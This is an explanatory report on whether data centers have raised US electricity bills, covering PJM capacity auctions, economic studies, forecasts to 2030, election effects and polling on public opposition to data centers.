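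The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. RTO Insider reported the estimate for 2025/26, and Utility Dive reported the one for 2027/28. The 2028/29 estimate is in the July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The 2026/27 figure is the monitor's $29.4 billion total for all four auctions minus the other three estimates.

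| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | mid-2026 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

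### Did data centers cause the jump?

Monitoring Analytics gets these estimates by rerunning each auction without the data centers in the demand forecast. It attributes the difference in total cost to the data centers.

Data centers accounted for 63 percent of the cost of the July 2024 auction, even though their demand equaled about 6 percent of the capacity PJM bought, because the market had almost no spare capacity left. Only 1,020 MW of generation and demand cuts went unsold, down from 8,530 MW in the previous auction. PJM's forecast for the July auction included 7,927 MW of data center demand. Without that demand, the surplus would have been roughly as large as before, and the price closer to its previous level.

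Estimates like this are hard to interpret because other factors were also big enough to tip the market. PJM had changed how it discounts power plants for unreliability, which reduced the capacity it could count. It had also left out some old plants that it was paying to stay open past their retirement dates. According to Utility Dive, state regulators estimated that leaving two of these plants, owned by Talen Energy, out of the following auction would add roughly $14.5 billion to its cost. The entire July 2024 auction cost only slightly more than that. If each of several causes was enough to produce most of the increase, their shares will add up to more than 100 percent, and none of those shares is an amount the industry could fairly be charged.

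The monitor says data centers did not cause all of the increase, but it calls their growth "the primary reason" for the tight market. This looks right, because the rule changes happened once, while data center demand in PJM's forecasts kept growing, from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW over the four auctions.

A price cap probably explains much of why the percentages in the table fell despite that growth. After the July 2024 auction, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with federal regulators, and in April 2025 they approved a settlement that set a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, according to S&P Global (2025). Every auction since has cleared at the cap, so more data centers can't push the total much higher. When PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 and the total was $13.3 billion higher, although sellers might have made different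 offers without a cap.

So far, high prices have attracted few of the new power plants they are supposed to encourage. In the latest auction, PJM bought 525 MW from new plants and upgrades and ended up 6,831 MW short of its target. In July 2025, more than 46,000 MW of projects had PJM's approval but remained unbuilt. PJM (2025) attributed this to permits, supply chains and changing project economics. It also warns that the cap can discourage investment. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

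Customers are also paying for data centers that haven't been built. These accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction. Developers often ask several utilities for power and build in only one place, so some of this demand may never appear. In November 2026 the monitor and several state officials who represent utility customers asked PJM to postpone its next auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*).

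### What this does to a household bill

Suppose a household is responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, or 0.003 MW. At the 2024/25 price, its capacity cost for a 30-day month is 0.003 × $28.92 × 30, which is about $2.60. At the 2025/26 price it is about $24. At the latest price it is about $29, and without the cap it would be about $50.

Few households' bills rose by the $22 implied by the first two figures. Many suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they don't depend on the auction price. PJM says the auction total is therefore not the total cost to customers. Dominion in Virginia, for example, buys capacity for its customers but also sells the capacity of its own plants, so it gets back part of what it pays when the price is high. In other states, utilities buy power for households through overlapping contracts that last up to three years, which spreads the increase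 over time.

In July 2024 the price was $466 around Baltimore and $444 in Dominion's territory, compared with $270 elsewhere, because power lines could not bring enough electricity into those two areas. Maryland's ratepayer advocate expected bills in the state to rise by 2 to 24 percent.

In the August edition of its report, Monitoring Analytics calculated that data centers, through their effect on the capacity auctions, added $10.48 to the cost of each megawatt-hour of wholesale power in the first seven months of 2026. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 more each month if its supplier passed on the full amount. This is a better estimate for an average customer than the 3-kilowatt example.

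But the total wholesale cost rose by much more than that in a year, from $79.57 to $116.53 per megawatt-hour. About $24 of the $37 increase was the cost of energy itself, which the monitor attributed mainly to fuel and to the penalty prices that PJM applies when power lines reach their limits. Many of those penalties came during the January storm. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers had raised energy and transmission costs as well. The $10.48 estimate excludes those effects, so it could be too low. It could also be too high, because it assumes that the rest of the market would have been the same without the data centers.

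### Grid upgrades and special contracts

Households also share the cost of new high-voltage lines, including those that PJM orders mainly to serve data centers. In October 2025, PJM was considering several plans for very large customers, and Monitoring Analytics (2025) noted that all of them would "require all customers to pay an allocated share" of the transmission upgrades. Other customers would therefore pay part of the cost of the lines even if a data center brought its own power plant.

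Utilities can also charge all their customers for connecting a data center to the grid if they classify the connection as part of the transmission system. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed on about $4.3 billion of these connection costs from a single year. JLARC found that data centers in Virginia pay for their own substations, but the lines leading to the substation are a separate cost with separate rules.

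Special contracts are harder to judge. A utility that wants to attract a data center can negotiate a private price with it and ask the state commission for approval, usually with the important numbers blacked out. If the price is lower than the cost of serving the data center, the utility can ask to recover the shortfall from its other customers the next time the commission sets rates. Outsiders can't check whether this is happening without seeing the price.

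A big new customer does not necessarily raise other people's bills. If the grid has spare capacity, a data center helps pay for lines and power plants that the other customers would otherwise have paid for alone. Bills can rise when the utility has to build something new, particularly if the data center later uses less power than it asked for. Several states have since written special rates for very large customers to deal with this.

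### Bloomberg's 267 percent

In the fall of 2025, Bloomberg analyzed wholesale electricity prices at tens of thousands of points on the grid, using data from the company Grid Status. In some places near data centers, prices were as much as 267 percent higher than five years earlier, according to Semafor's summary, *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). That figure became the most repeated number in the debate.

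The finding was real, but it described wholesale prices in the most extreme locations, not household bills. The fact-checking site PolitiFact concluded that Senator Elizabeth Warren had misrepresented the data in citing the number, although it also said that data centers were a big driver of prices in some areas.

Suppose the wholesale price at one point on the grid rises from $15 to $55 per megawatt-hour, an increase of 267 percent. That adds 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $36 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. If the household used to pay $120 a month, its bill would rise by 30 percent, which is substantial but far less than 267 percent. Most utilities also average their costs over a wide area, so people living near the data center wouldn't pay the whole $36.

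A bigger problem is that Bloomberg compared April 2025 with April 2020, when much of the country was in lockdown and energy was extremely cheap. PJM's average energy price for 2020 was about $22 per megawatt-hour, the lowest since the market opened in 1999. By the first half of 2025 it was about $52, so prices had more than doubled across the region, including in places with no data centers nearby. Estimating what data centers added would require comparing the increase near them with the increase at similar places farther away. The 267 percent figure isn't based on that comparison, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of their effect on anyone's costs.

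### The elections of November 2025

The first of the high capacity prices took effect on June 1, 2025. Five months later, Virginia and New Jersey elected governors, and Georgia filled two seats on the commission that regulates its electricity rates. Rhodium Group called affordability the top concern in both races for governor, and noted that even Georgia's "usually uneventful" regulator elections were getting national attention.

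The link between the auction and household bills was clearest in New Jersey. State regulators had announced that typical bills would rise by 17 to 20 percent in June, largely because of the capacity price. The Democratic candidate, Mikie Sherrill, promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates. The Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, blamed the state's Democrats and their energy policies, and promised to take New Jersey out of a regional program that charges power plants for carbon emissions. Sherrill won by about 14 points.

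In Virginia, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger said that data centers should pay their fair share of energy costs, but did not propose stopping their construction. The Republican, Winsome Earle-Sears, blamed the state's 2020 clean energy law. Spanberger won by about 15 points.

Kamala Harris had carried both states by about 6 points in 2024, and Sherrill and Spanberger improved on her margins by 8 to 10 points. If anger about data centers had been a major cause, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of them in the world, should have moved much further toward the Democrats than New Jersey, which has far fewer, but it moved only slightly further. An unpopular Republican president is a simpler explanation for the shift in both states, as are the cuts to the federal workforce in Virginia. High bills may have helped Sherrill and Spanberger, but both parties campaigned on them, and voters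 angry about their bills still had to decide whom to blame.

Georgia is the best evidence that bills changed votes, because the election was for seats on the state's Public Service Commission, which mainly sets utility rates. Two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, defeated Republican incumbents with more than 60 percent of the vote, in a state that Donald Trump had won by 2 points a year earlier. They campaigned against the six rate increases that the commission had approved for Georgia Power since 2023, and said that households shouldn't have to subsidize data centers. The incumbents lost despite a freeze on base rates through 2028 and new rules for charging data centers.

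Georgia isn't in PJM, though, so the capacity auctions didn't affect its bills. Much of the increase there paid for fuel and for two new nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle, which Georgia Power had started planning long before the AI boom. Turnout was low, and Atlanta's mayoral election on the same day brought out Democrats, but turnout alone is unlikely to explain a margin of more than 20 points. Voters were probably punishing the commission for their bills, with data centers as one more reason to distrust it.

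Only a few candidates campaigned mainly on data centers. One was John McAuliff, a Democrat who ran for Virginia's House of Delegates in a district covering parts of Loudoun and Fauquier counties. He attacked the Republican incumbent, Geary Higgins, over data centers and won narrowly. Democrats gained 13 seats in the chamber in that election, so McAuliff might have won without the issue.

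## 2025 and 2026: economists test whether data centers raised bills

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) reported that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the states where electricity use grew most. The paper came out a month before Georgians voted out two of their utility regulators. Other economists then estimated the effect of data centers in particular, with results ranging from a 6 percent fall in household prices to a 5 percent rise in retail prices.

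The fall is harder to believe, since extra demand normally makes things more expensive.

### How a new customer can lower the price

Regulators set retail electricity prices so that a utility recovers its total costs. Roughly:

average price = (fixed costs + variable costs) / units sold

Customers have to pay for a utility's fixed costs, such as wires and power plants, however much electricity they use. Variable costs are mostly fuel, or power that the utility buys on the market. Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, with fixed costs of $900 million and variable costs of $40 per megawatt-hour. Two data centers then arrive, one after the other. Each uses 1 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as a 114 MW facility running nonstop.

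| Situation | Fixed costs | Variable costs | Megawatt-hours sold | Average price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | $900 million | $400 million | 10 million | 13.0 cents |
| First one arrives, grid has room | $900 million | $440 million | 11 million | 12.2 cents |
| Second one needs a new plant, built cheaply | $960 million | $480 million | 12 million | 12.0 cents |
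| Second one needs a new plant, built expensively | $1,100 million | $480 million | 12 million | 13.2 cents |
| Nobody builds a plant in time, and power costs $60 | $900 million | $720 million | 12 million | 13.5 cents |

A new customer lowers the average price when serving it costs less per unit than customers already pay on average. The first data center easily meets that condition. The second meets it if a new plant costs $60 million a year, but not if it costs $200 million.

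In the last row, the utility buys all its power on a market where supply is short. It pays the higher price on all 12 million megawatt-hours, including those for households, so a fairly small increase in demand is expensive for everyone. PJM's capacity auction works in much the same way.

Households don't necessarily pay the average price, either. If the first data center negotiates a price of 6 cents, it covers its own variable costs and contributes $20 million toward the fixed costs. Everyone else then pays 12.8 cents, which is less than before the data center came but more than the average. If it negotiates 3 cents instead, everyone else pays 13.1 cents, slightly more than before.

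The order can also be reversed. In *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, Crampes and Estache (2026) used a simple market model and concluded that existing customers are likely to be worse off in the short run and recover later. The order depends mostly on how much spare capacity there is when the data centers arrive.

### A study based on highways

The main evidence that data centers lowered prices comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by the economists Watten, Bistline and Blanford. Two of them work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. The three argue that until 2024, conditions in most of the country were like those of the first data center in the table. In the mid-2010s, for example, wholesale power in the Northeast cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, while customers paid more than 10 cents.

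They think the argument holds even where a utility has to build new power plants. They estimate that the fixed cost of a new gas plant is just under 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, including a reserve margin and a recent 60 percent jump in construction costs. Adding 4 cents for wholesale power gives about 8 cents, well below the national average price of 12 cents. The estimate leaves out new transmission lines, which can be a large part of the cost.

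To test the argument, they collected household electricity prices and data center capacity for the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024. Simply comparing states with many data centers to states with few could mislead in either direction. Developers look for cheap power, so data centers could appear to lower prices just because they were built where prices were already low. Developers also want a quick connection to the grid, and if utilities that connect customers quickly charge more, data centers could appear to raise prices.

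Economists can get around this with an instrumental variable, which influences where data centers go but has no other connection with electricity prices. Watten and colleagues used the miles of interstate highway in each state under the federal plan of 1947. Fiber-optic cables usually follow highways and data centers follow the cables, but the planners could not have based the routes on electricity prices in 2020.

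The economists used highway miles, along with population, economic output and household electricity use, to predict how much data center capacity each state would have. They then checked whether states with more predicted capacity had lower household prices than other states in the same region. The prediction leaves out capacity that developers built in a state because its power was cheap, so this comparison should be fairer than one based on actual capacity.

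They estimated that household prices fell by about 0.4 percent for every 10 percent increase in data center capacity. The average household lived in a state where capacity grew roughly fivefold between 2019 and 2024, or 160 percent on their logarithmic measure, which implies a fall of about 6 percent. The fall is relative to what prices would have been without the data centers, so it is consistent with the rise in most people's bills.

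### Problems with the 6 percent

The figure is probably too high, even on the study's own evidence. It combines capacity growth since 2019 with an effect that Watten and colleagues estimated from all ten years. The effect was half as large when they used only 2019 to 2024, which would make the fall closer to 3 percent.

The instrument is also weak. Economists measure this with the F statistic, which is higher when the instrument better predicts the suspected cause. They usually want at least 10, and the main estimate has 7.8. A weak instrument makes ordinary margins of error unreliable, so Watten and colleagues used a test that allows for it. The test gives a fall in electricity prices of between 1.4 and 12.1 percent for what they describe as a doubling of capacity. That rules out an increase, but only if highways have no other connection with electricity prices.

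Highway miles could easily be linked to electricity prices through a state's size. Big states tend to have more highway miles, and they may also have cheap land for wind farms, which would lower prices, or long power lines serving few customers, which would raise them. Controlling for population and economic output removes part of this problem. The estimate also changed little when the economists controlled for new wind, solar and gas plants.

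But the 1947 plan is the same every year, so the method can't use it to compare a state with its own past. It compares neighboring states instead, and any lasting difference between them that correlates with highway miles could look like an effect of data centers. California, Florida, New York and Texas each count as a whole region, so they have no neighbors to be compared with and add almost nothing to the result.

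Watten and colleagues found hardly any effect with simpler methods. When they compared each state with its own past, without the instrument, the fall was less than a tenth as large. When they looked at year-to-year changes, the effect was zero with or without the instrument. They suggest that savings take years to reach customers, which may be right because regulators change rates slowly. But the results would look the same if data centers had no effect and the instrument was capturing the effect of something else.

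State averages can also miss an increase in one utility's territory, and comparing neighboring states misses any increase they share. If data centers in Virginia raise the price of power across PJM, households in New Jersey and Pennsylvania both pay more, and the difference between those two states doesn't change. Watten and colleagues tried to measure effects on adjoining states, but the instrument had an F statistic of 0.6 for that estimate, which makes the result useless.

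EPRI's utility funding is a reason for some caution, because utilities profit from building for new customers. EPRI had also made the average-cost argument earlier, in its 2025 report *Win-Win Watts*. However, the authors published the zero results and the weak F statistic themselves, and anyone can get most of their price data from the government.

They also warn that the effect could reverse. Gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and federal approvals for wind and solar projects have stalled. If data centers use less power than utilities planned for, other customers could have to pay for unneeded plants. Their data end in 2024, before the first of PJM's high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025.

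The study is decent evidence that data centers had not caused a large, general increase in household prices by 2024, but much weaker evidence that they lowered them.

### Other studies of the years before 2025

Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to explain why electricity prices rose in some states and fell in others between 2019 and 2024, using eight factors that included growth in electricity demand from all sources. Demand growth of 10 percent typically lowered a state's price by 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Much of the recent increase in utilities' costs came from repairing and replacing old wires, and states with growing demand could spread that cost over more sales.

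Other factors mattered more in the states with the biggest increases. California's average price rose by 6.2 cents after inflation, more than twice as much as any other state's, mainly because of wildfires. Wildfire costs rose from 1.7 percent of the revenue the state's three big utilities needed to collect in 2019 to 17 percent in 2024. Natural gas added about 0.9 cents to prices between 2021 and 2023 in the ten states most exposed to its price. In Maine, the largest utility's charge for storm repairs grew from about 0.1 cents in late 2020 to 1.8 cents in late 2024. Rooftop solar and state requirements to buy renewable power were also associated with higher prices in some places.

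This is a correlation across 48 states, and high prices could cause part of it by driving businesses away or discouraging people from using electricity. Wiser and colleagues argue that customers respond too slowly for this to matter much over five years. They didn't separate data centers from other new customers, such as factories.

The Berkeley researchers also disagree with Watten and colleagues about who benefited. Watten and colleagues found that households gained the most and businesses much less. In the Berkeley study, the link between growing demand and lower prices was weaker for households and no longer statistically significant. The Berkeley result fits the price record better. According to the World Resources Institute's article *What's driving US electricity prices?*, commercial and industrial prices fell by 0.3 and 0.2 cents after inflation between 2019 and 2024, while household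 prices rose faster than business prices.

Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, and collaborators matched 2,277 data centers in 24 states with households' answers to Census Bureau survey questions about their electricity bills from 2014 to 2024. According to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), bills were about $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data center, compared with an average bill of $164. The difference was borderline statistically significant. When the researchers compared places that had similar bills before the data center opened, the difference fell to $0.90 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

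Comparing ZIP codes is a weak test because a utility normally charges the same rates across its whole territory. If a data center raised those rates, its neighbors and customers 50 miles away would pay the same increase, and the comparison would not detect it. Garimella's group therefore repeated the analysis for whole utility territories. Depending on how they weighted the utilities, the estimated effect was an increase of $0.35 a month or a decrease of $2.00, and neither was statistically different from zero.

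Garimella (2026) later wrote in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that through 2024 data centers didn't raise bills and in some places lowered them. That claim is stronger than these numbers support. The group didn't find an increase, which makes a big one unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

Yue and Zeng, the Georgia Tech researchers who studied local jobs, did find that retail electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened, in counties where the utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* presents this as a hidden cost of data centers. Yue and Zeng, more cautiously, say the effect on electricity was harder to determine than the others they measured.

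Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Garimella's. One data center is a big new customer for a small utility, which may have to buy extra power or build a line for it and has few other customers to share the cost. The same data center would barely affect a utility with millions of customers. So 5 percent may be about right for some small utilities, but it isn't a reliable estimate for the whole country.

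Alvarez and colleagues also found higher electricity prices. Like the highway study, theirs used old fiber-optic routes to predict where data centers would go, but it compared counties instead of states and covered 1995 to 2020. The increase nearly disappeared when they compared only counties within the same state. In a revised version, they replaced their instruments with one based partly on terrain suitable for laying long-distance cable, and found price increases that "emerge later".

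Two studies built on the same idea about fiber got opposite answers, which is a reason for caution. In both, most of the effect comes from comparing states, which differ in many ways besides data centers. Neither found much of an effect within a single state.

### Evidence from 2025 and later

The best study that includes 2025 covers wholesale electricity prices. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled the country's 3,368 large fossil-fuel generating units, with the fuel and running costs of each. For every hour from 2021 to 2025, the model meets demand with the cheapest units available. The economists ran it with and without the data centers and found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent on average nationwide, and by much more near the biggest clusters.

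If wholesale power costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and a household uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, a 2 to 6 percent increase adds about $0.70 to $2.20 to its monthly bill. Garimella's comparisons could easily miss an amount that small. The 2 to 6 percent range is wide partly because companies don't publish how much of their capacity they use, so Kay and colleagues tried several assumptions. Their model holds the supply of power plants fixed, so it leaves out any plants that companies built because they expected data centers.

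Kay and colleagues doubt that spreading fixed costs will be enough to protect households. They calculated that new demand lowers bills only if fixed costs make up a very high share of them. At the invented utility, the first data center saves everyone money, but a rise in the wholesale price from $40 to about $48 would erase the whole saving. That 20 percent increase matches their more moderate projection for 2028. A utility that buys from the same market but gets no data center of its own would have no saving to offset the increase.

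In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) writes that the earlier pattern no longer holds in PJM. Between July 2024 and July 2025, average retail prices rose by as much as 19 percent in PJM's states, and capacity prices were one of several causes. Wiser contrasts PJM with North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, where inflation-adjusted prices fell while demand grew substantially, partly because cheap local energy was plentiful.

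Some writers also see the effect of data centers in national prices. Brookings' *Confronting and addressing rising energy bills linked to data centers* reports that electricity costs have risen 42 percent since 2019, compared with 29 percent for consumer prices in general. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, reports that electricity in American cities rose from 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2019 to 19 cents in early 2026, and argues that households are already paying for the power plants and lines that data centers need. After inflation, the Brookings figures imply an increase of about 10 percent, but that includes the effects of wildfires, storms, gas prices and other causes, so it doesn't measure how much data centers contributed. Brookings notes that secret contracts make that share hard to identify.

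### Forecasts to 2030

The most quoted forecast, from Carnegie Mellon University, predicts that average bills will rise 8 percent nationwide by 2030, and as much as 25 percent in places like Virginia, according to EnergySage's *You're paying for AI on your electric bills*. EnergySage, which runs a marketplace for home solar panels, puts the 25 percent at about $70 a month. That would require a starting bill of $280, far above the $164 average in Garimella's data. *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the claim that data centers have been shifting costs onto other customers. It cites the Berkeley study and JLARC's review of past rates, but concedes that both cover only the past.

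Kay and colleagues forecast only wholesale prices through 2028. If companies build the data centers they have proposed and run them heavily, prices could be 50 percent higher than without that growth. In the more moderate scenarios, the growth adds $5 to $20 per megawatt-hour, or $4.50 to $18 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours, if its supplier passes on the full increase.

The most detailed forecast is for Texas. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what the state's grid would need in 2030 to serve 371 announced projects with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts. Existing demand on the grid ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts between May and October. They estimate that household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in those months, or about $15 a month for a household using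 900 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and new transmission for the rest.

The estimated increase depends heavily on where companies can build power plants, and also on who pays for transmission. If companies can build new gas plants next to the data centers, the increase drops to 0.92 cents, because less power has to cross crowded lines. If data centers paid no share of transmission costs, the increase would be 1.87 cents. The main estimate would range from 1.28 to 2.26 cents with weather like that of other recent years.

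Developers probably won't build all 371 projects, but the increase in wholesale prices wouldn't shrink in proportion. In the model, a quarter of the announced demand produces about 60 percent of the full increase. Zhou and colleagues assume that planners add power plants and lines together, in the cheapest combination. If Texas built only power plants and batteries, the investment would cost $16.7 billion a year instead of $4.5 billion.

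### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main estimates into dollars a month. It applies percentage changes in retail prices to Garimella's average bill of $164 and assumes 900 kilowatt-hours of use for the other rows. The conversions are rough, especially for Yue and Zeng, who measured retail prices, not household bills.

| Estimate | Period and place | Part of the bill | Change per month |
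|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2019 to 2024, 48 states | All of it | $4 to $10 lower |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | 2014 to 2024, utilities in 24 states | All of it | $2.00 lower to $0.35 higher |
| Yue and Zeng | After a data center opens, counties with local utilities | All of it | About $8 higher |
| Kay and colleagues | 2021 to 2025, nationwide | Wholesale energy | $0.70 to $2.20 higher |
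| PJM's market monitor | January to July 2026, PJM | Capacity | Up to $9.40 higher |
| Zhou and colleagues | Summer 2030, Texas (forecast) | Wholesale energy and transmission | $8 to $15 higher |

Much of the dispute arises simply because the estimates cover different years, places and parts of the bill, though NRDC's *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, an article from an environmental group, calls it "as much a matter of perspective as math". Two of the estimates could both be right. The market monitor's figure covers capacity costs in one region after its market ran short. Watten and colleagues measured the whole household price, in years when most utilities had spare capacity, and only relative to neighboring states.

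Nationally, data centers probably changed household bills by a few dollars a month at most through 2024, and it isn't clear whether they raised or lowered them. Even in Virginia, where data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity, prices rose about as much as the national average. Some small utilities may have been exceptions. In California, where prices rose most, wildfires explain the increase far better than data centers do.

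In PJM, data centers have been raising many households' bills since June 2025. The increase is clearer in New Jersey than in Virginia, where Dominion's plants reduce the auction's effect on bills. Data centers can raise bills even for people who live nowhere near one and whose utility has gained no big customer to share its fixed costs.

Outside PJM, there is little good evidence yet on retail prices after 2024. Prices could still fall when data centers arrive in places with spare capacity and cheap local energy, provided they pay more than it costs to serve them. Texas may not have spare capacity for long. According to Zhou and colleagues, without new power plants or lines, its grid would fall short by about a tenth of the electricity it could deliver in the summer of 2030.

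## March 2025 to autumn 2026: public opinion turns against data centers

In March 2025, three months before PJM's first high capacity price took effect, 65 percent of American voters supported building data centers across the country and 14 percent opposed it. By April 2026, support had fallen to about 36 percent and opposition had risen to 53 percent. These figures come from a series of online surveys of registered voters in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). In early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers in their own communities, so a lot of the early support was probably goodwill toward something unfamiliar.

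### Surveys that repeated a question

Differences in wording between two firms' polls can look like a trend in opinion, so the best evidence comes from pollsters who asked the same question more than once.

The climate and energy news site Heatmap repeatedly polled registered voters about having a data center near their home. Its *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) reports that opposition rose between August 2025 and May 2026. According to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026), support fell from 43 percent to 21 percent over that period, and opposition rose from 42 percent to 71 percent. Heatmap reported that opposition had reached 75 percent by August 2026.

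Politico's polls, conducted by the London firm Public First, initially showed much more support for data centers. In January 2026, 37 percent of Americans supported a data center within three miles of their home and 28 percent opposed it. By July, 24 percent supported it and 41 percent opposed it, BTW Media reported. In October, opposition reached 50 percent, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

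Two other series cover shorter periods. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares surveys of adult citizens from early spring and early summer. The most recent survey is Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, which polled likely voters in mid-November.

| Series | Location in the question | Percent opposed |
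|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Across the country | 14 (Mar 2025), 42 (Dec 2025), 53 (Apr 2026) |
| Change Research | Local area | 26 (Mar 2025), 52 (Dec 2025), 65 (Apr 2026) |
| Change Research | Near home | 40 (Mar 2025), 64 (Dec 2025), 73 to 74 (Apr 2026) |
| Heatmap | Near home | 42 (Aug 2025), 71 (May 2026), 75 (Aug 2026) |
| Politico | Within three miles of home | 28 (Jan 2026), 41 (Jul 2026), 50 (Oct 2026) |
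| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Local area | 49 (Feb-Mar 2026), 61 (Jun-Jul 2026) |
| Rasmussen Reports | Own community | 52 (Jul 2026), 57 (Nov 2026) |

The first two organizations aren't fully independent of each other, because Embold Research, which does Heatmap's polling, is an arm of Change Research. But the other three also found opinion moving in the same direction, using different samples and questions, so the shift is real.

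The polls don't show clearly when the public turned. By December 2025, Change Research found opponents of local data centers well ahead of supporters. A month later, Politico's poll still had supporters ahead, and *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) described most voters as "blasé" or even mildly positive. Many people had probably not thought about the subject, and their answers depended on how the pollster asked.

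Americans' beliefs about the effects of data centers also became more negative. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that the share of Americans who said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in August. The share who said they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 percent. Even for tax revenue, the main thing counties hoped to gain, the share who said they were mostly bad rose from 12 to 21 percent.

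In Wisconsin, 55 percent of registered voters said in October 2025 that the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. That rose to 70 percent by February, according to Marquette Law School (2026), and to 78 percent by August, according to WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette poll, told Pluribus News that this was the fastest change in the poll's 15 years in the state. Some of the change may come from the wording of the question. The October question mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a project after local opposition, and the July one did not, according to WisBusiness' *Marquette poll shows further drop in voters’ data center views* (2026).

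### Less popular than a nuclear plant

The most quoted comparison in the debate, between data centers and nuclear plants, comes from Gallup's March 2026 poll. Interviewers telephoned 1,000 adults and asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support artificial intelligence technology in the United States. They also asked about a nuclear plant in the area "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." Both questions offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, and their order varied.

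Gallup (2026) found that 71 percent of respondents opposed a local data center, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant. Forty-eight percent strongly opposed the data center, compared with 34 percent for the nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Gallup's two questions match closely, but each one states the building's purpose. The reactor supplies electricity, which everyone uses, while the data center supplies AI, which many people distrust. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore reflect opinions about the purpose rather than the building.

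Men and women also differed more over the nuclear plant than over the data center. Gallup's figures add up to 67 percent of women and 38 percent of men opposed to the plant, compared with 76 percent of women and 68 percent of men opposed to the data center. Many men who would accept a reactor nearby wouldn't accept a data center, so general nervousness about hazardous facilities is a poor explanation for the result.

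Data centers are also less popular than more ordinary kinds of local development. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, covers an August survey by Public First on ten kinds of local development. Support exceeded opposition by 43 points for new housing, 21 points for a warehouse, and 2 points for a power plant or other electrical infrastructure. For a data center, opposition exceeded support by 20 points, 46 percent to 26 percent. When asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent preferred to leave it empty and 33 percent chose a data center.

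The warehouse is the most useful comparison because it looks much like a data center from the road. The housing result differs from the Redfin survey, in which apartments were almost as unwelcome as data centers, but many people may have taken "new housing" to mean detached houses.

### Why polls from the same months differ by 30 points

The ITIF survey ran from August 8 to 12. TechRadar reported that Heatmap's poll, in which 75 percent of respondents were opposed, took place in mid-August. The two polls were too close together for a shift in opinion to explain the 29-point difference between them.

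Much of the difference comes from people who take neither side. The last column below leaves them out and shows opponents as a share of people who answered for or against. The first two rows show the two versions of a question that Change Research tested in April.

| Poll (2026) | Location in the question | Oppose | Support | Neither | Opposed, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, Apr, AI mentioned | Across the country | 55% | 35% | 10% | 61% |
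| Change Research, Apr, AI not mentioned | Across the country | 51% | 37% | 12% | 58% |
| Change Research, Apr, both versions | Local area | 65% | 25 to 26% | about 9% | 72% |
| Gallup, Mar | Local area | 71% | 27% | 3% | 72% |
| Heatmap, May | Near home | 71% | 21% | 8% | 77% |
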